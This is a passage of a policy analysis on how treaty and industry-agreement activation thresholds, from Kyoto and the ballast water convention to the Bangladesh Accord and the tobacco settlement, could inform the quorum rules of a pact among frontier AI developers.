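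The concessions and Putin's statement that they helped are both on record. The bargain itself is conjecture, although many observers believed there was one. Christopher Weafer, a strategist at a Moscow bank, said Russia had clearly traded its support for better terms, according to India Environment Portal's *Conditional support*. A World Wildlife Fund expert quoted in Jamestown Foundation's *Putin Moves To Back Kyoto Protocol* said the economics ministry wanted to use Kyoto as a bargaining chip. Neither of them took part in the talks. If there was a bargain, it brought Russia only one step closer to joining the WTO, which it did not do until 2012.

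Scholars disagree about how much the bargaining mattered. Henry and Sundstrom (2007), in *Russia and the Kyoto protocol*, conclude that Putin delayed partly to secure concessions in other negotiations and partly to learn what Russia stood to gain or lose. They think he ratified to gain leverage elsewhere and to present Russia as a good member of the club of advanced states. McLean and Stone find that the outcome of bargaining over the protocol itself did not affect which countries ratified. They put more weight on incentives that the EU offered separately, such as EU membership for some countries.

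If both are right, the forest allowance may have gone to a country that would have ratified anyway, while the trade deal made more of a difference, though its link to Kyoto is harder to prove.

Russia is an unusually clear example of a party holding out for concessions. The Carnegie Endowment judged that ratifying Kyoto would cost Russia nothing, and Physics Today lists it among three countries that had already cut their emissions to the required level. Russia still waited more than three years after the American withdrawal to ratify. A developer with a veto over an AI pact could also hold out for concessions even if the pact barely affected it, for instance if it had no large training run planned.

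### Paris: fast because it asked little?

Governments adopted the Paris Agreement on 12 December 2015. To take effect, it needed at least 55 parties that together produced at least an estimated 55 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Sixty parties had joined by 21 September 2016, enough to meet the first threshold, and 74 parties with 58.82 percent of emissions had joined by 5 October, according to Bioenergy International (2016). The agreement took effect on 4 November. The United Nations' *Paris Climate Agreement to Enter into Force on 4 November, 2016* (2016) calls this extremely swift for a treaty that required so many ratifications and had two thresholds.

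The Paris Agreement took effect quickly in large part because its obligations are weak. Each country chooses its own emission target and must report its progress, but is not legally required to reach the target. President Obama joined without asking the US Senate, which would have been very hard to do if the agreement had imposed binding cuts.

But a country may be slow to join a treaty even when it has to do little under it, as Russia was with Kyoto. The Paris threshold itself left countries with less to gain by waiting. It was a share of the whole world's emissions, and no country produces close to 45 percent of them, so none had a veto. China and the United States, with about 38 percent between them, joined on the same day in September 2016, and after that few countries could have expected anything in return for joining. Russia didn't join until 2019, but this didn't delay the agreement's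 entry into force.

The European Union also changed how it joined, ratifying on 5 October with seven of its members instead of waiting for the other 21 (Permanent Mission of Hungary to the UN, *EU and first string of its member states setting the Paris climate*, 2016). If it had waited for all its members, the slowest parliament could have delayed the agreement for everyone.

We can't separate these causes with a single treaty. The largest emitters were probably willing to join because the obligations were weak, and so few tried to profit by waiting because none had a veto. An AI pact with similarly weak terms might also start quickly, as the voluntary White House Accord did, but it would slow development only if the developers chose to slow down.

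Starting quickly did have one legal effect, which was to delay the United States' withdrawal. A party cannot give notice that it is leaving Paris until three years after the agreement takes effect for it, and leaving takes another year. When the Trump administration decided in 2017 to withdraw, the United States therefore had to remain a party until November 2020, although the agreement required very little of it in the meantime. Russia faced no such wait when it dropped its ratification of the test ban treaty.

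### Ballast water: a threshold nobody could locate

Ships take on ballast water for stability and can carry invasive species in it from one ocean to another, so the Ballast Water Management Convention requires them to treat the water. The convention was to take effect twelve months after 30 states with at least 35 percent of the world's merchant tonnage had joined, according to the text published by the UK Government (2021). The clause gives no date for measuring the tonnage, and each state's share keeps changing because shipowners can register their vessels under a different country's flag and fleets grow at different rates.

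By February 2015, 44 states with 32.86 percent of world merchant tonnage had joined the ballast water convention. An insurance executive quoted in Howard's *BWMC's Entry Into Force Imminent* (2015) expected the remaining share to follow shortly. Morocco, Indonesia and Ghana joined in November. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, then announced that, subject to checking, Indonesia's ratification would be enough to reach the threshold, according to The Maritime Executive's *More Signatories Still Needed For BWM Convention* (2016).

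The checking took months. IMO (2015) explained that it normally receives tonnage figures twice a year, in December for treaties and in June for setting members' fees. Based on the June figures, the states seemed to have passed 35 percent by a very small margin, but those figures included unverified data, and some parties had since gained tonnage while others had lost it. Industry sources told Seatrade Maritime (2015) that the margin was as little as 0.02 or 0.03 percentage points.

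In January 2016, IMO's *Insufficient tonnage to trigger entry into force despite recent ratifications* put the total at 34.56 percent at most. The final figure was 34.35 percent, according to ECO Magazine's *IMO*. The total had seemed to meet the 35 percent threshold but was 0.65 points short, more than twenty times the margin people had been arguing over.

| Date | Latest state to join | Parties | Share of tonnage |
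|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2015 | Ghana, Indonesia, Morocco | 47 | 34.35% |
| March 2016 | Belgium | 48 | 34.82% |
| June 2016 | Peru | 51 | 34.87% |
| September 2016 | Finland | 52 | 35.14% |
| October 2016 | Panama | 53 | 53.28% |

Two more states joined after Belgium, yet the total just before Peru joined was 34.81 percent, slightly lower than in March, according to CNSS's *BWM Convention still 0.13% short in tonnage terms as Peru accedes* (2016). The earlier parties' share of world tonnage had fallen by more than the two new states added.

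Finland had 0.14 percent of the world fleet. Before it joined, Chambers reported in *Finnish ballast water convention approval to trigger global ratification* that its accession would bring the total to 35.01 percent. IMO (2016) gave the official count as 35.1441 percent. About half of the rise since June therefore came from changes in the tonnage figures. If those changes had gone the other way, Finland's share would not have been enough to reach the threshold.

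ABS (2015), which certifies ships, noted that nobody could be sure whether the convention would take effect on 24 November 2016, twelve months after Indonesia's ratification. Under the scheme that governments recommended at the time, an existing ship had to meet the new standard at its first renewal survey after the convention took effect, so the owner of a ship due for survey in early 2017 couldn't tell whether to buy a treatment system for it. The convention took effect on 8 September 2017.

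Panama could have ended the wait at any time. It had 18.02 percent of world tonnage, more than any other country, but joined only six weeks after Finland completed the quorum, according to IMO (2016). It had no veto, since the other countries reached the quorum without it. Panama may have wanted to avoid imposing new costs on the shipowners who pay to fly its flag, though this is conjecture.

Once the convention was in force, members had to treat ships from non-member states no more favourably in their ports than their own ships. Owners therefore gained little by registering ships in a non-member state, and more states joined. The convention now has 83 parties with 90.98 percent of tonnage, according to Maritime Risk International's *Invasive treaty*. As with Montreal, a quorum well short of full membership was workable because the treaty also constrained those who stayed out.

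### Fixed and moving baselines

A fixed baseline avoids this kind of confusion. Under Kyoto, everyone could work out from one table which combinations of countries would meet the threshold. Paris used a compromise, counting the latest figures countries had reported by the day of adoption. Those figures came from different years but couldn't change afterwards.

Kyoto's fixed emissions figures had two flaws, but neither explains Russia's veto. The figures were almost fifteen years old when the protocol took effect, which is the usual objection to fixed figures, and they left out Ukraine, which had an emission limit but hadn't submitted its figures in time. Including Ukraine would have removed the veto only if Ukraine had emitted more than Russia did in 1990. If everyone else's emissions had stayed the same, Russia's would have had to fall by 89 percent for updated figures to remove it.

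AI developers could not use figures that old, since one large data centre can change a developer's share of compute in a few months. But a baseline updated daily would be worse than the shipping one. A developer that disliked the pact could raise the total by buying computing power just before the count, and a signatory could lower it by shifting work to a partner outside the pact. Later signers would have to trust whoever produced the latest figures.

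Regular snapshots avoid most of this. An auditor could measure the shares on a published date and use them for the next six months, even if they changed in the meantime. The IMO's practice of using December figures for treaties was similar. According to ABS, the 47 states had 34.07 percent using the figures for the end of 2014, so the IMO could have said at once that they had not reached the threshold. The trouble began when it tried to work out the exact tonnage on the days that the last three states joined.

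Drafters can also choose a threshold that tolerates errors in the compute figures. Among the five developers with 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent of compute, every combination adds up to a multiple of 5. A threshold of 80 percent equals one of these totals, so an error of a tenth of a point could decide whether A, B and the two smallest developers had activated the pact. At 77.5 percent, the same combinations would be enough, but any combination's total could be wrong by up to 2.5 points without changing the result. With so few developers, drafters can list all the combinations and set the threshold between two possible totals. The ballast water convention's drafters could not have done this, because dozens of small fleets could bring the total to almost any figure.

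### Is a second test worth having?

The Kyoto Protocol, the Paris Agreement and the ballast water convention each reached the required number of parties before the required share, so the headcount did not delay entry into force. Reaching the share took another two weeks for Paris and two and a half years for Kyoto. In February 2015, the ballast water convention had 14 more states than it needed but was still short of the share.

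A headcount is still useful if a few very large parties could reach the share alone. The United States, Russia and Japan had 62 percent of the emissions counted towards Kyoto's threshold, so without the headcount they could have activated a global treaty on their own. But parties with little to give up can meet the headcount, as they did for the nuclear weapons ban. Most of Kyoto's ratifiers were developing countries without emission limits, and Tuvalu counted as much as Japan towards the 30 states required for the ballast water convention.

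Additional tests can also work against each other. The Hong Kong Convention on ship recycling required 15 states with 40 percent of world tonnage to join before it could take effect. Their yards also had to be able to recycle at least 3 percent of their combined tonnage a year, measured by their best year in the previous ten (IMO 2016). A state with a large fleet and no recycling yards therefore helped meet the tonnage test but made the recycling test harder. Members with 1,000 units of tonnage needed 30 units of recycling, and if a state with 500 more joined, they needed 45. Governments adopted the convention in 2009, and it took effect only in 2025.

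A combined quorum for AI developers should avoid this. If it requires a minimum number of members and a share of a fixed total, a new signature can never move the pact further from activation. That could happen if the pact instead required members' safety spending to equal a certain percentage of their combined revenue, because a large developer that spent little on safety would lower the percentage by signing.

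## Agreements among rival companies: Bangladesh factory safety and US tobacco

Rival companies have also used activation conditions. In March 2012 the American clothing company PVH, which owns Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, signed a memorandum with unions and campaign groups on making its suppliers' factories in Bangladesh safer. The programme would start only once four companies had signed, and a year later only two had. Then the Rana Plaza building collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people. Within a month, more than 40 companies had signed a successor agreement that had no quorum.

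It is tempting to conclude that the quorum had been the obstacle. The details point mostly to other causes.

### A quorum of four

PVH (2012) announced that the programme would take effect when "at least three other well-known international brand owners or retailers" had signed. Clean Clothes Campaign and Maquila Solidarity Network, campaign groups on the other side of the contract, give the same total of four or more major buyers in *The History behind the Bangladesh Fire and Safety Accord* (2013). Clean Clothes Campaign's *Accord on Fire and Building Safety* mentions five, which is probably a slip. "Well-known" could have caused the same arguments as "at or near the frontier", but too few companies signed for anyone to have to interpret it.

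The quorum kept PVH from paying for the programme alone, and it probably also ensured there was enough money to run it. According to Maquila Solidarity Network's *Bangladesh Fire and Building Safety Agreement*, each company would contribute in proportion to its production in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year. Two companies could provide at most $1 million a year and four at most $2 million, but some costs, such as hiring a chief inspector, would be about the same either way.

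PVH also promised to make good-faith efforts on its own if nobody else joined. That promise needed no quorum, but a court would have had trouble deciding whether PVH had kept it.

The German retailer Tchibo became the second signatory in September 2012. Gap would have been the third, according to Maquila Solidarity Network's *Gap pulls out of Bangladesh fire safety program* (2012), but it withdrew on 2 October after more than a year of talks. Even if Gap had signed, the programme would have needed one more company to take effect.

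### Why the other companies stayed out

Most of the known objections concerned the agreement's terms. At a meeting in Dhaka in 2011, officials from Walmart and Gap said that many of Bangladesh's 4,500 factories needed extensive repairs and that it was "not financially feasible" for brands to pay for them, according to minutes obtained by Bloomberg News for *Wal-Mart Nixed Paying Bangladesh Suppliers to Fight Fire* (2012). Scott Nova, head of the Worker Rights Consortium, one of the campaign groups, said that Gap later objected to paying higher prices, disclosing its factories and making the contract enforceable. Gap would not discuss the negotiations. A company with those objections would have refused to sign whether the quorum was two companies or ten.

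The quorum also meant that a third company could take credit for signing without being bound until a fourth joined. No company did so between September 2012 and April 2013. Either companies thought a fourth signature would soon follow, or they didn't want a contract of this kind on any terms.

In November 2012 a fire at the Tazreen garment factory killed at least 112 workers, but no new companies joined the agreement. The next month Walmart, Tesco, Carrefour and Migros proposed a separate plan through an industry body. According to the two campaign groups, this plan lacked binding dispute resolution and did not require buyers to commit to prices or orders.

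### After Rana Plaza

Rana Plaza collapsed on 24 April 2013. On 5 May the unions issued a revised text, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, and gave companies until 15 May to endorse it. H&M, the largest buyer of clothes from Bangladesh, announced on 13 May that it would sign. Inditex, which owns Zara, followed within minutes, according to The Irish Times' *H&M, Primark, agree Bangladesh safety plan*. C&A, Tesco and Primark followed within hours, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Large retailers agree on factory safety plan* (2013).

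Clean Clothes Campaign's *We made it!* (2013) lists the 31 companies that had joined the Accord by the deadline. International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement* gives how many there were in 2015.

| Date | Event | Companies committed |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | PVH signs the memorandum | 1 |
| September 2012 | Tchibo signs | 2 |
| November 2012 | Tazreen fire | 2 |
| 24 April 2013 | Rana Plaza collapses | 2 |
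| 13 May 2013 | H&M and four others announce | 7 |
| 15 May 2013 | The unions' deadline | 31 |
| 23 May 2013 | Formal signing of the Accord | More than 40 |
| 4 July 2013 | | 67 |
| July 2015 | | 220 |

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) sets no minimum number of signatories. PVH and Tchibo had already committed, so if the Accord had kept the old quorum of four, H&M and Inditex would have filled it within minutes of H&M's announcement. Dropping the quorum therefore can't explain why dozens more companies joined.

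The Rana Plaza collapse explains much more, although the Tazreen fire had shown that deaths alone might not be enough. Rana Plaza killed about ten times as many people, and several other things changed in the following weeks. An online petition aimed at H&M and Gap gathered more than 900,000 signatures. The unions softened some terms at the companies' request. Signatories no longer had to move orders to another Bangladeshi factory when they dropped an unsafe one, and they could help pay for repairs through loans or joint investments instead of higher prices. In return, the companies accepted a five-year programme instead of a two-year one. Because all of this happened within three weeks, nobody can say how many companies would have signed the 2012 text after the collapse.

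H&M said the agreement "would need a broad coalition of brands", yet it committed when only two other companies had done so and without a clause to protect it. The deadline may have served in place of a quorum, because each company knew that the others had to decide in the same few days. Jyrki Raina, the head of the union federation IndustriALL, said that companies joining late could not influence decisions already made. This gave companies a reason to sign quickly instead of waiting to see who else signed, as a quorum would let them do.

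A quorum of two would have started the programme in September 2012, seven months before Rana Plaza collapsed. But PVH might have refused to sign on those terms, and the inspections might not have reached the building. The Irish Times did not name PVH or Tchibo among the known buyers from the factories there.

Partial coverage was also worth having, because a company that paid for inspections made its own suppliers' factories safer whether or not its rivals did the same. By the deadline the Accord covered more than 1,000 factories, over a fifth of the 4,500 that Walmart and Gap had mentioned. Signing did not put a company at much of a disadvantage. A campaigner quoted in Inter Press Service's *U.S. Retailers Holding Out on Bangladesh Safety Agreement* (2013) put the cost at about ten cents a garment. In terms of the six-firm model, the loss *d* that each outsider imposed on a member was small,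 so even a low quorum left members better off.

### The American alternative

Gap said in May 2013 that it was "six sentences away" from signing and wanted changes to reduce its legal liability. Nova called the concern a ruse. On 10 July, Gap, Walmart, Target and 14 other North American retailers announced a separate five-year pact, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. They pledged $42 million, plus more than $100 million in loans and other financing for factory owners, according to Chain Store Age's *North American retailers offer Bangladesh safety plan* (2013).

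Spread evenly over 17 companies and five years, $42 million is about $494,000 per company per year, just under the $500,000 maximum that the Accord could ask of a company for its running costs. So the American retailers were apparently willing to pay for a programme but refused the contract's other obligations. The Accord gave unions as many seats as companies on its governing committee, and a union could take a company to binding arbitration and enforce the award in the company's home courts. The Alliance gave workers' representatives no role in its governance and did not oblige its members to pay for repairs, according to the International Labor Rights Forum's *Labor Rights Watchdogs Call Walmart/Gap Plan a Sham*. The Forum was hardly neutral, since it had signed the Accord as a witness, but its claims here are about what the documents required.

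A holdout can respond to public pressure by joining a weaker agreement. If an AI pact activates once four developers have made "comparable" commitments, the fourth commitment could be a promise that nobody can enforce. Requiring developers to sign the same text prevents this, though it also excludes a developer whose own rules are stricter but worded differently.

### Tobacco: a quorum of states

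In the 1998 Master Settlement Agreement, 46 US states dropped their lawsuits against the major cigarette companies over the costs of smoking. The companies agreed to make annual payments in perpetuity and to accept marketing restrictions, including a ban on targeting young people. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids reports that this ban has stopped some advertising in magazines with many young readers.

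Part of the agreement depended on a quorum of states rather than companies. According to testimony before the North Dakota Legislature, the state would receive its money "when 80% of the states get 80% of the allocations". The test combined a headcount with a share of the payments, much as Kyoto's did with a share of emissions. If the states fell short, the money would stay in escrow until 30 June 2000. The companies had already deposited their first $2.4 billion. The table of contents in the copy held by the Idaho Attorney General (2018) lists disbursements that did not depend on this final approval separately from payments due only after it.

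The tobacco settlement's 80 percent quorum of states was easier to reach than the same quorum would be among AI developers. The states were waiting to be paid, and any state that stayed out would have had to resume suing the companies. The settlement is therefore poor evidence that 80 percent of an industry will accept restraint.

The escrow is a more useful model. In the schemes discussed earlier, a party could sign at little risk while the quorum was far off, then withdraw as the quorum got close. If each AI developer had to deposit a large sum on signing and lost it by backing out, its signature would be a more credible commitment. Developers would get their deposits back if the pact hadn't activated by a fixed date.

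### Lower payments when outsiders grow

Four major companies signed the tobacco settlement first, and others joined later. Cigarette makers that didn't join owed no annual payments under it, so they could charge less and take customers from those that did. The settlement addressed this with a non-participating manufacturer adjustment, which reduces members' payments when outsiders gain market share.

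Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *NPM Adjustment & Model Statute* sets out three conditions for a cut, all of which had to hold:

- The four original companies shipped fewer cigarettes in the previous year than in 1997.
- The members' combined market share was less than 98 percent of what it had been in 1997.
- An outside firm found that the settlement was a significant factor in the loss of share.

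For instance, if the members had 99 percent of the market in 1997, their share had to fall below 97.02 percent before any cut was possible. The third condition kept them from getting a discount for losses they would have suffered anyway, but it required someone to judge why smokers had changed brands.

A state that passed and enforced a model law was exempt from the cut even if the settlement had cost the members market share, as a bill file from the Alaska Legislature explains. These laws require outside manufacturers to pay into escrow based on how many cigarettes they sell in the state, according to CSP Daily News' *Tobacco Cos. Forge Deal Over MSA Disputes*. Outsiders therefore lost some of the price advantage they had gained by staying out.

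This put the cost of leakage on state legislatures, which, unlike the cigarette companies, could make those companies' competitors pay into escrow. Each state now stood to lose money if its legislature didn't do so. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions also penalised outsiders, but its members imposed the penalty themselves. A drawback of the tobacco design is that a state that wants its full payment has a reason to protect the market share of the companies it sued. Critics who call the AI companies' proposals a cartel would have a stronger case if a government's income depended on the leading developers staying ahead.

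Outsiders gained enough market share to cause decades of legal disputes. The members held at most 100 percent of the market in 1997, so whenever they met the second condition, outsiders had more than 2 percent. The parties were disputing ten years of adjustments at once, and the California Attorney General's *NPM Adjustment Settlement Agreement* covers those years, 2003 to 2012. According to CSP Daily News, the disputes related to the escrow laws, and the settlement gave Philip Morris USA alone a credit of about $450 million.

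The parties kept arguing after that. Under the Nebraska Attorney General's *2018-2022 NPM Adjustments Settlement Agreement* (2020), a company that disagreed with the auditor's decision not to cut its payment for 2020, 2021 or 2022 first had to deposit into a disputed payments account the largest amount it could be owed. The Nebraska Attorney General's *2023 and 2024 NPM Adjustments Settlement Agreement* extended the arrangement for two more years. A formula for measuring leakage evidently doesn't end the bargaining, but it gives the parties a narrower question to bargain over than whether to have a pact at all.

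### A slowdown that loosens as outsiders gain

The adjustment reduced the need for a high quorum. The willing companies could start without every competitor because their payments would fall if they lost too much business. An AI pact could similarly activate at a modest quorum. An auditor would measure outsiders' share of compute every quarter, and the restraint required of members would decrease as that share grew.

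Suppose members relax their slowdown by 3 percent of its original size for each percentage point of compute share that outsiders gain. Under the full slowdown, outsiders gain 5 points a quarter, and they gain proportionally less as members relax it. After one quarter, 85 percent of the original slowdown is left, and after *n* quarters, a fraction 0.85ⁿ is left.

| Time since activation | Restraint left | Outsiders' gain with the adjustment | Outsiders' gain without it |
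|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 85% | 5 points | 5 points |
| One year | 52% | 16 points | 20 points |
| Two years | 27% | 24 points | 40 points |

The pact fades over two years instead of collapsing the first time an outsider does something alarming. That is better than OpenAI's April 2025 clause, which a single rival can activate. If an outsider joins, the formula stops counting its compute against the members, and the limits on them tighten again.

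But in this example the safety benefit shrinks along with the members' losses. The tobacco adjustment reduced what companies paid but not the limits on their marketing. A slowdown has no separate payment to reduce unless a government attaches one, for example by charging every developer a levy on large training runs and refunding part of it to members when they lose share. The refund would compensate members for leakage without requiring them to speed up.

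### How AI developers differ

The clothing brands made their promises to unions, and the cigarette companies made theirs to US states. The unions had seats on the Accord's committee and could take a company to arbitration, and the states could go to court. Because the unions and states wanted the promises kept, no company had to rely on its rivals to enforce them. The brands were also large buyers, so they could require a factory to make repairs by threatening to take their orders elsewhere.

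AI developers have no obvious equivalent. No union bargains for their researchers across the industry, and no group of customers buys enough from all of them to set safety terms. Campaigners pressed clothing brands to join a safety pact, but some AI subscribers have sued developers over an alleged one, in the September class action. A government is the most likely counterparty, and separate contracts with a government might be easier to defend under antitrust law than a contract among rivals.

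Outsiders also catch up faster in AI than in tobacco. The tobacco adjustment compared each year's sales with those of 1997, and the parties could safely argue about the result for years because a small cigarette maker needs a long time to threaten a large one. By the LessWrong commenter's estimate in May 2026, xAI was about five months behind the leaders. If the auditor took one quarter to measure the shares and another to settle objections, an outsider that far behind could catch up before the members' obligations changed. An AI pact would need to apply the adjustment immediately and settle disputes later.

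Money was also a reasonable remedy in the tobacco case because the members' losses were mostly financial. They lost sales when smokers switched to an outsider's brand, and a lower payment made up for some of that. An AI developer that slows down can lose its position to a rival it considers reckless. A refund won't restore its lead, or compensate everyone else if the rival then builds something dangerous. Adjusting obligations could therefore persuade a developer that mainly worries about lost revenue to join. It would do little to persuade one that fears what an outsider might build, and that developer would still have reason to insist that the outsider join first.

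## Who counts as a frontier developer, and what each rule would require in 2026

There is no agreed list of frontier AI developers, and small changes in how a pact defines or measures its members can determine who holds a veto. The tobacco settlement, by contrast, could start with four companies that everyone recognised as the major cigarette makers.

### Definitions already in use

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, regardless of the developer's revenue. California's SB 53, as recorded in the AGORA database of AI laws (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer", which has more duties, must also have had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year,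 including its affiliates' revenue.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same two figures, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that companies that only host, license or build on other developers' models don't count as frontier developers. Under that rule, ten makers of AI applications could not activate a pact by themselves, though they could under a plain headcount. Anthropic supported both laws and a transparency bill in Illinois, SB 315, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

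The revenue threshold is partly a political compromise. California's legislators raised it from $100 million to $500 million to satisfy the bill's opponents, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York first defined large developers by compute, then switched to California's revenue test.

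It is unclear which companies these laws cover. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 applies to five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but it also states that no current model reaches 10²⁶ FLOP. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a company is a frontier developer under SB 53 only if it has trained, or started to train, a model above that threshold.

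When Anthropic offered in June 2026 to pause if developers "at or near the frontier" did, it had a definition it could have used in the offer. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposed that regulation cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An earlier Anthropic proposal had set a lower revenue threshold of about $100 million, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*.

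Membership of an industry body would be simpler to check. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists the members of the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit for AI safety, as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A pact that needed all six could start without xAI or any Chinese developer, but Amazon and Microsoft could each block it.

### Training compute

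Lawmakers like training compute because a developer can estimate it before a run begins, but outsiders can't easily check it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, reports in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that it has had only limited data on closed frontier models since early 2025.

A larger training run also doesn't always produce a more advanced model. Epoch AI judges that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than it used for the older GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. A FLOP threshold high enough to exclude minor developers might therefore exclude DeepSeek too.

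Training runs would be a poor basis for weighting developers in a share threshold. Epoch estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, not to the final training runs that a FLOP threshold would count.

### Computing power in use

The total computing power each developer uses is a better basis for shares. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates this for five American developers at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The last two columns are calculated from those estimates. For the final column, one developer's estimate is set to the bottom or top of its range while the other four stay at their medians.

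| Developer | Median, million H100e | 90% range | Share of the five | Share at bottom and top of its range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28.4% | 22–33% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 25.8% | 18–36% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19.4% | 15–26% |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16.3% | 11–24% |
| xAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10.0% | 9–11% |

By coincidence, these shares are close to those of the five invented developers, A to E. At an 80 percent threshold, a developer needs more than 20 percent to hold a veto, so OpenAI and Google have one and Anthropic falls just short. But Google would lose its veto at the low end of its range, and Anthropic or Meta would gain one at the high end of theirs.

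Ordinary business deals could also change the result. If about 36,000 H100e moved from xAI to Anthropic, Anthropic would have a veto. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic a whole data centre, with about 300,000 H100e. If nothing else had changed since December, that deal would have raised Anthropic's share to 24 percent and cut xAI's to 5 percent.

The rules for what to count matter as much. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on chips that OpenAI's figure probably leaves out. According to Epoch AI, including this kind of use would raise the totals of both OpenAI and Anthropic by roughly 25 percent. Anthropic's share would then be about 22 percent, which is again enough for a veto.

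About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference, which is running finished models for users. A company with a popular chatbot therefore counts for more in the quorum than one that does the same research but has fewer customers. Drafters could count only the compute used for research and training, but chips can switch between that work and inference, and a developer could relabel them just before the count.

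Counting compute by owner instead of by user would be much worse. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Google owned roughly 5 million H100e, Meta 2.3 million and xAI about 0.55 million. If the pact counted only what the five developers or their parent companies owned, Google would have 64 percent of the total and Meta 29 percent. Those two could activate the pact without the other three, and OpenAI's signature would add almost nothing to the total.

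The threshold also has to be a share of the developers' combined compute, not the world's. Epoch thinks the five together probably used less than half of all AI compute at the end of 2025, since much of the rest powers uses such as recommendation systems and smaller models. On that estimate, a pact requiring 80 percent of world compute could not start even if all five signed.

### Revenue

Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to a regulatory filing reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Most public revenue figures for OpenAI are annualised, which means they project a recent month's revenue over a full year, and no outsider has audited these projections.

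Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $25 billion in February 2026. She reported that Anthropic's had passed $30 billion that spring, implying growth of 58 percent since the end of February. Anthropic's annualised revenue was therefore about $19 billion at the end of February, for a combined total of about $44 billion.

Comparable figures for the others are missing. Google includes business use of its Gemini models in its cloud operations, which makes its AI revenue hard to separate. Counting affiliates' revenue, as SB 53 does, would remove the need to separate it, but Google and Meta earn so much from advertising that the two could probably reach 80 percent of the five developers' revenue on their own.

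Revenue also changes too quickly for a yearly count. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier. A pact that used revenue from the previous calendar year would still have counted Anthropic at $4.59 billion in December 2026.

### Capability

A developer most wants to know how soon an outsider could catch up. On the May scores cited by the commenter on the employee pledge, Meta was about 4.4 months behind the leader and xAI 5.3. A test that included every developer within four months of the leader would have left out both companies, which a six-month limit would have included. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei wrote in his second essay that the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months, so a 12-month limit would usually include at least one Chinese developer.

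Capability scores can help decide who counts as a frontier developer, but they are poor weights. If the May scores were converted to shares, OpenAI, Meta and xAI would be almost equal, and a share threshold would in effect count developers.

Rankings also change with the benchmark and the month. In May, Epoch thought Google seemed to trail OpenAI and Anthropic in coding by AI agents. By late November, Google was claiming first place on a coding index. Public scores also leave out unreleased models. Anthropic has paused new frontier releases, so it could appear to fall behind and even drop off a list based on public models.

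### The rules applied to seven developers

The table uses the seven developers named in the employee pledge: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The compute row is calculated from Epoch's medians for December 2025, and the revenue row from the February 2026 figures. Neither set of figures covers the two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

| Rule | Who holds a veto | Who could stay out |
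|---|---|---|
| All seven | All seven | Nobody |
| Any five of the seven | Nobody | Any two, including OpenAI and Google |
| 80% of compute in use | OpenAI and Google | Any one of Anthropic, Meta and xAI, or DeepSeek and Alibaba together |
| 80% of AI revenue | OpenAI and Anthropic, if the other five earn less than $51 billion between them | All of the other five, if they earn no more than $11 billion between them |

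The result in the compute row holds across a wide range of estimates of China's compute. DeepSeek and Alibaba would need more than 1.5 million H100e for a joint veto. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That implies a total of about 2 million, of which the two companies would need about three-quarters. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* instead estimates demand, at a minimum of about 431,000 H100e for inference plus a training cluster of about 128,000. By that count, the whole country would fall far short of a veto.

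As with the employee pledge, the five-of-seven rule would require every American developer to join if neither Chinese company did. If everyone joined except OpenAI and Google, the pact would start without the two developers that used 54 percent of the American group's compute.

Under the revenue rule, OpenAI and Anthropic might activate the pact by themselves, which is the agreement Sacks told them to make. Google, Meta and xAI would not be bound by it. Those three used 52 percent of the five American developers' compute in December, so a pact with 80 percent of the revenue could leave out more than half of the compute. The revenue rule also gives little weight to developers that give their models away or keep them for internal use, even though such developers can still reach the frontier.

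The revenue rule could also create a third veto holder without warning. If Google's AI revenue alone passed $11 billion, the two leaders could no longer reach the quorum without Google. Nobody outside Google can say with confidence whether its AI revenue is above that amount.

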